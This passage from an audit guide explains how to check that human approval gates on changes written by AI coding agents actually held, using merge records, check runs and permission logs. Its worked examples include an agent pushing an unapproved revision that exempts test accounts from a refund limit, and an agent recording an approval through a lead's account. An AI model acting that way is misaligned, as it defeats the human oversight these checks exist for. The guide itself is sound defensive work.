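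Under this definition, if an agent uploads the refund code from its own account and one engineer approves it, only one trusted person has agreed to the merge. The merge can still have the core gate property, but the team would need a second human reviewer to meet the definition. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a *trusted robot*, such as a program that updates software libraries, if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent fits this exception poorly, because one engineer can change what it writes through her brief even if she can't change its software.

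Under SLSA, if a revision enters the branch while a control is off, even if it is off for only ten seconds, the record of continuous enforcement has to start again from a later revision.

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. It doesn't list writing software as a high-risk use, so these rules don't normally apply to a coding tool. If a company uses an agent to build a high-risk product, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness, the rules apply to that product, but they don't by themselves require a person to approve each change to its code. The auditor should also check whether the company's industry has rules for software changes.

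### From the boundary to the exceptions

The auditor first identifies the *boundary*, the event that should have waited for approval. She can find likely checkpoints in the branch rules, the deployment workflow and the harness's settings. The refund change has a boundary at the merge into main, where a reviewer accepts the code, and another at deployment, where the payments lead accepts the migration and the setting. If a team runs its main tests between merge and deployment, the auditor has to get the evidence of testing from the deployment boundary.

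The auditor should report the results for each boundary separately. In Bashi AI's last two weeks, 267 of 273 merges (98%) had the core gate property. That overall rate doesn't show that all six failures were among the seven merges into working branches, which the company's rule didn't cover. Each boundary also needs a start date, because a merge made before the rule existed can't have broken it.

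Next, she *lists every change that crossed the boundary*. She should start from the branch's history, because a list of pull requests omits anything that someone pushed directly. Manji compared the two and found seven commits that had reached main without a pull request, all during the first two days, while the team was setting up the repository. Every commit on the production branch either was a release merge or had already passed through main. The payments company also has to list changes to its production settings and live database, which may not be in Git.

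The list should include merges by automated programs, even if the company treats them differently. Manji reports library updates separately. Of the 51 updates during setup, 24 had the core gate property, as did all 12 later ones. An auditor who left out automated merges without saying so would give the impression that people had reviewed everything.

For each change, the auditor then *joins the reviews, checks and merge* by revision and time. Matching them by pull request number isn't enough, because one pull request can contain many revisions. She also needs every attempt at the required check. GitHub's API returns only the latest by default, so she could miss a run that failed before the merge if a later one passed. An export of reviews may include dismissed approvals, which she has to leave out.

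A script can now recompute the core gate property for every merge. Manji's script made about a thousand read-only requests to check 786 pull requests, so a team could run it on a schedule. Testing every merge is much more informative than testing a small sample, because an auditor who checks 25 random merges and finds no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

The last step is to *explain each exception*:

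| What the script finds | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|
| No approval before the merge | Whether an administrator was exempt, someone suspended the rule, or the approval came later |
| An approval of an earlier revision | What changed between the two revisions, and why the approval still counted |
| A failed check | Whether enforcement was off, or a merge script read the wrong status |
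| A check still running at the merge | Whether someone restarted it just beforehand |
| No check started before the merge | Whether the merge came too soon, or the records are incomplete |

A record may be missing only because the platform no longer has it. Manji therefore looked for positive evidence of each failure, such as an approval dated after the merge. Of the 24 failures from 28 September onwards, 20 had such evidence. The other four had never received an approval, so there was no review to retrieve.

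Manji expects an auditor to distinguish a change that someone approved afterwards, under a recorded emergency procedure, from one that nobody ever approved. One Bashi AI release went into production during the security repair and was approved five hours later. The auditor should check that the emergency was recorded before the merge, because otherwise someone could declare an emergency later to excuse merging without approval.

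### Algorithm 1, line by line

Manji publishes the test as *Algorithm 1*. It starts with a merged pull request's author, merge time and head commit, and takes the rest from GitHub's records:

| Line | What it does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects reviews with the state "approved", from an account other than the author's, submitted before the merge | To exclude self-approval and approval after the fact |
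| 2 | Sets *approved* to true if one of these names the head commit | To exclude stale approvals |
| 3 | Collects runs of the required check on the head commit that started before the merge | To exclude tests of other revisions and tests that began too late |
| 4–5 | If there are no such runs, sets *checked* to false | So that a later pass can't make up for a missing test |
| 6–7 | Otherwise, selects the run that started last | So that an early pass can't hide a later failure |
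| 8 | Sets *checked* to true if that run succeeded and finished before the merge | To exclude failed and unfinished tests |
| 9–10 | Ends the condition and returns true only if both *approved* and *checked* are true | Because either one alone is not enough |

The printed algorithm doesn't test whether an approval is the reviewer's latest verdict before the merge, although Manji's definition requires this. Suppose a reviewer approves the refund code at 10:00, then finds a fault and requests changes at 10:10, and an administrator merges the same revision at 10:20. The printed algorithm can still find the 10:00 approval and pass the merge.

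An auditor who uses the algorithm should first reduce each reviewer's history to their latest verdict before the merge. She should ignore plain comments at this stage, because a reviewer who approves and then adds a remark hasn't withdrawn the approval. She should also be careful with dismissals, because line 1 stops counting an approval once GitHub marks it as dismissed, which can hide a decision that was valid earlier.

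Line 3 finds the required check by name, but the tests behind a name can change. Bashi AI's check, called `test`, was a single job until 7 October, when the team split it into parallel jobs and gave the name to a final job that starts only after the others have finished. The final job takes only seconds, but if it started before the merge, the other jobs had already finished. The algorithm doesn't look for a database security test added the next day, because that test runs only after a merge.

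If a team removed every test from the job but kept its name, merges would still pass. The auditor therefore needs to know what the check contained throughout the audit period.

### Four merges from one day

Suppose the payments company merges four pull requests into main on 12 November 2026, all opened from the refund engineer's account. Times are in UTC, and hashes are shortened to seven characters.

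| | 311 | 314 | 318 | 322 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving account | Second engineer | Second engineer | Second engineer | Technical lead |
| Revision approved | `9c41e7a` | `5b20d3f` | `71fd0c2` | `c3a95b8` |
| Time of approval | 10:31:20 | 13:40:05 | 16:20:15 | 17:04:12 |
| Head commit merged | `9c41e7a` | `e87a916` | `71fd0c2` | `c3a95b8` |
| Check on head started | 10:02:10 | 13:52:30 | 16:29:40 | 16:50:30 |
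| Check passed | 10:09:45 | 13:59:50 | 16:36:55 | 16:58:02 |
| Merged | 10:33:05 | 14:01:10 | 16:21:00 | 17:05:40 |
| *Approved* | True | False | True | True |
| *Checked* | True | True | False | True |
| Core gate property | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The checkpoint held on pull request 311. The second engineer approved the revision that merged, after the check had passed on it. She approves with a security key that no agent can use, so the auditor has good evidence that a person approved it.

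Pull request 314 has a stale approval. The engineer approved `5b20d3f`, but the refund engineer's agent then pushed `e87a916`. The auditor compares the two revisions and finds that the new one exempts test accounts from the refund limit, which nobody approved. She then checks the branch rules and finds that the team hadn't turned on dismissal of stale approvals.

Pull request 318 merged more than eight minutes before its tests began. The next day, its page shows an approval and a passing check, much like the page for 311, so an auditor can find the problem only by comparing the times. The code turned out to be fine, but nothing made the merge wait for the tests. The auditor should look for a change to the branch rules shortly before 16:21.

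Pull request 322 passes every check in the algorithm. However, the session transcript shows that an agent sent the approval through the technical lead's account, and no record shows who decided to approve it. As with the 71 merges at Bashi AI, the auditor can report that another account approved the right revision in time, but not whether a person accepted it. She can ask the lead, but an answer given months later is weaker evidence than a record made on 12 November.

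### Where to look for each answer

| Question | Source | Does it distinguish a person from a program? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved this revision? | GitHub's review records | Only if agents can't use people's accounts | Dismissed approvals stay in the pull request's history |
| Did the tests pass first? | GitHub's check runs | Not needed | Old histories may be incomplete, so save the results at the merge |
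| Who allowed this command? | The harness's permission log | Partly | As long as the company's own log store keeps it |
| What did people tell the agent? | Session transcripts | Partly, because agents can also send each other instructions | Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days |
| Which branch rules applied? | GitHub's audit log, or the team's own change log | Only if agents can't use administrators' accounts | The settings page shows only the current rules |
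| Who authorised the release? | The deployment system's authorisation record | Yes, if the agent can't use the channel | As long as the company keeps it |

The limit on transcripts can be a serious problem if the audit covers several months. Abdo and Brom had trouble even with work they had finished only weeks earlier. The main session transcripts survived for only three of their seven projects, and they could recover the reports from only 111 of the 132 calls they knew of to the reviewing agent. A company that wants to use transcripts as evidence should copy them, before the harness deletes them, to storage that agents can't edit.

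Transcripts can also show how an approval came to be recorded in another document. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, each specification, plan and task list has a status field, which the agent updates after the user approves in words. This field helps an auditor find the checkpoint, but because the agent wrote it, the auditor has to read the user's words in the transcript to see whether the user agreed.

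### What the permission logs record

Claude Code and Codex can both send permission decisions to a company's log store, but someone has to turn this on first, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Even then, Claude Code leaves out the text of prompts and commands unless an administrator enables them separately. Without the commands, the auditor might learn that someone allowed a shell command at 14:02 but not whether it listed a folder or ran the refund migration.

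The company should also lock the export in its centrally managed settings. Otherwise, a developer's or repository's settings can turn the log off, so a gap in the log doesn't show that the agent was idle.

For each decision, Claude Code's log has a field for its source. Anthropic documents six values:

| Source | What happened | Did a person decide on this command? |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | A rule, the permission mode or an earlier grant settled it, or the prompt itself failed | No |
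| `hook` | A hook returned the decision | Only if the hook asked someone |
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes", either once or for the rest of the session | In an interactive session, yes |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes" and asked not to see this prompt again | In an interactive session, yes |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | In an interactive session with a recent version, yes |
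| `user_abort` | The user closed the prompt, or interrupted the turn, without answering | No, but the harness treats it as a refusal |

In an interactive terminal session, the log records the three values for a "Yes" or "No" only when the user makes that choice. In sessions run by a script or another program, it records the same value for later commands that match a saved choice, even though nobody saw those commands. An auditor needs to separate the two kinds of session before counting `user_permanent` entries as human decisions, or she could count one click hundreds of times. Until version 2.1.216, the log also recorded some failed prompts as `user_reject`, so an older log can contain refusals that nobody gave.

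Claude Code logs a "user prompt" even for turns it starts on its own, so the event doesn't prove a person typed anything. When people direct Claude through a shared Slack channel, it works under the organisation's identity, and the user fields don't identify who asked.

Codex records whether a decision came from the configuration or the user. In March 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's code to log approvals by its automatic reviewer separately, as `automated_reviewer` (OpenAI, 2026). Logs from earlier versions may not separate these approvals from people's, so the auditor should check the version number, which Codex includes with each event. An older OpenAI description of the log also lists `approved_for_session` as a possible decision, so one choice by a user may cover many commands.

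If command details are on, the auditor can follow an approved command to a merged change. Claude Code gives the decision and the result the same identifier. When the command creates a commit, the result includes the commit's hash, which she can look up in the pull request. She should compare the command in the decision and result entries, because a permission decision can change the command before it runs. The same identifiers appear in session transcripts, but Anthropic warns that the transcript format can change with any release.

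An auditor also needs a history of the harness's settings. Anthropic describes a hook that records each change to a settings file during a session, with its time and source, and can block the change. The example saves this record in the user's home folder, where an agent with access might be able to edit it. A company that relies on the record as evidence should send it elsewhere.

### How strong is the evidence?

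Each of the following claims needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A gate was configured | The branch rules or harness settings on one date |
| The gate was in force throughout the period | A complete history of the rules, from a log that agents can't edit |
| This change met the gate's conditions | The core gate property, recomputed from the original records |
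| A person made the decision | An approval through a channel that no agent can use |
| The person examined this revision | A record of what they saw, and of something they tested or found in it |
| The person could have stopped it | A refusal that the same gate enforced |

Some of these claims may be true even when others are false. A gate may reliably stop refused changes even though the reviewer never reads them, or a reviewer may be careful but an agent can bypass the gate. The auditor should therefore report which claims she can support instead of giving the checkpoint a single grade. For pull request 322, she can support the first three if the history of the branch rules is complete. For 311, she can also support the fourth, but the approval alone doesn't show that the engineer examined the code.

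Ordinary platform records rarely show what a reviewer examined. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that GitHub ties an approval to the state of the diff but not to the evidence the reviewer used or the version of the policy. They also found that an auditor can't reconstruct what the approver saw from Claude Code or Cursor permission logs alone. The payments team's authorisation record fills this gap for the release by keeping a copy of the evidence.

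The team can support the last claim with the results of its paired approve-and-reject test. The auditor can also check that no version the payments lead refused appears in the deployment log, unless she approved it later. But a refused version's absence from the log is only weak evidence that the gate works, because the agent may not have tried to deploy it after the refusal.

### Did anyone really look?

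Review time is better evidence that a reviewer didn't read a change than that she did. If a 900-line change first appears on GitHub at 10:00:00 and she approves it at 10:00:40, she can't have read it unless she saw the code somewhere else first. If she approves it at noon, she may have spent the two hours reading it or doing something else.

Even a very short review time can mislead when a change has several revisions. A reviewer may spend an hour on the first revision and seconds on the last, after an update that didn't change the diff she had reviewed. The auditor should look at the time spent on every revision, not just the one that merged.

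Average times are even harder to interpret. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hour during setup to 21.7 hours after the team began working under the approval rule. Other changes could also have lengthened it. Scripts were now merging changes one at a time, the team had restructured its tests, and one week included a backlog of 174 merges. Manji therefore treats the increase only as context, not as evidence of more careful review. Claude Code's optional tracing measures how long each command waited for permission, but this includes any time the user was away.

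*Comments* are useful if they contain something the reviewer could have learned only by examining the change. "I ran this five times and it failed three times" is better evidence than a summary of the diff, especially if the failures appear in a log. A comment's length is a poor guide to how carefully the reviewer read the change. The engineer who approved Bashi AI's stack left a review of 459 to 870 characters on each of its eight pull requests, but agents may have drafted the text. A reviewer may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding no problems.

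*Rejections* show that someone or something objected. A reviewer who refuses 5% of changes may be more careful than one who refuses 1%, or may receive worse code. If an agent found every fault and the reviewer passed its findings on, the rejections are evidence that the agent examined the changes. Reviewers who are judged by their rejection rate may start refusing changes over trivial matters. The auditor can learn more from reading a few rejections than from the rate, by checking whether each reported fault was real and whether the next revision fixed it.

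*Seeded changes* test the reviewer directly. The team puts a known fault into a change and sees whether the reviewer stops it. For the refund limit, someone could prepare a release in which the production setting is 200 instead of 20,000 and the other evidence looks normal. If the payments lead approves it, the team knows she either didn't look at the limit or didn't understand what she saw.

When a team tests a checkpoint by planting a fault in a release, a control outside the process under test should keep the release out of production even if everyone approves it. At least one person who isn't reviewing the release should know about the fault and remove it afterwards. Reviewers should know that the team runs these tests, but not when.

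A good result on seeded faults can still mislead. Catching an obvious fault shows less about a reviewer than catching a subtle one. Reviewers who see many seeded faults will start to expect them, so the tests should be rare, but rare tests give small samples. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten faults, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The team should also record how she found each fault. If her review agent flagged all nine and missed the tenth, the result shows how well the agent reviews but gives little evidence of what she would notice on her own.
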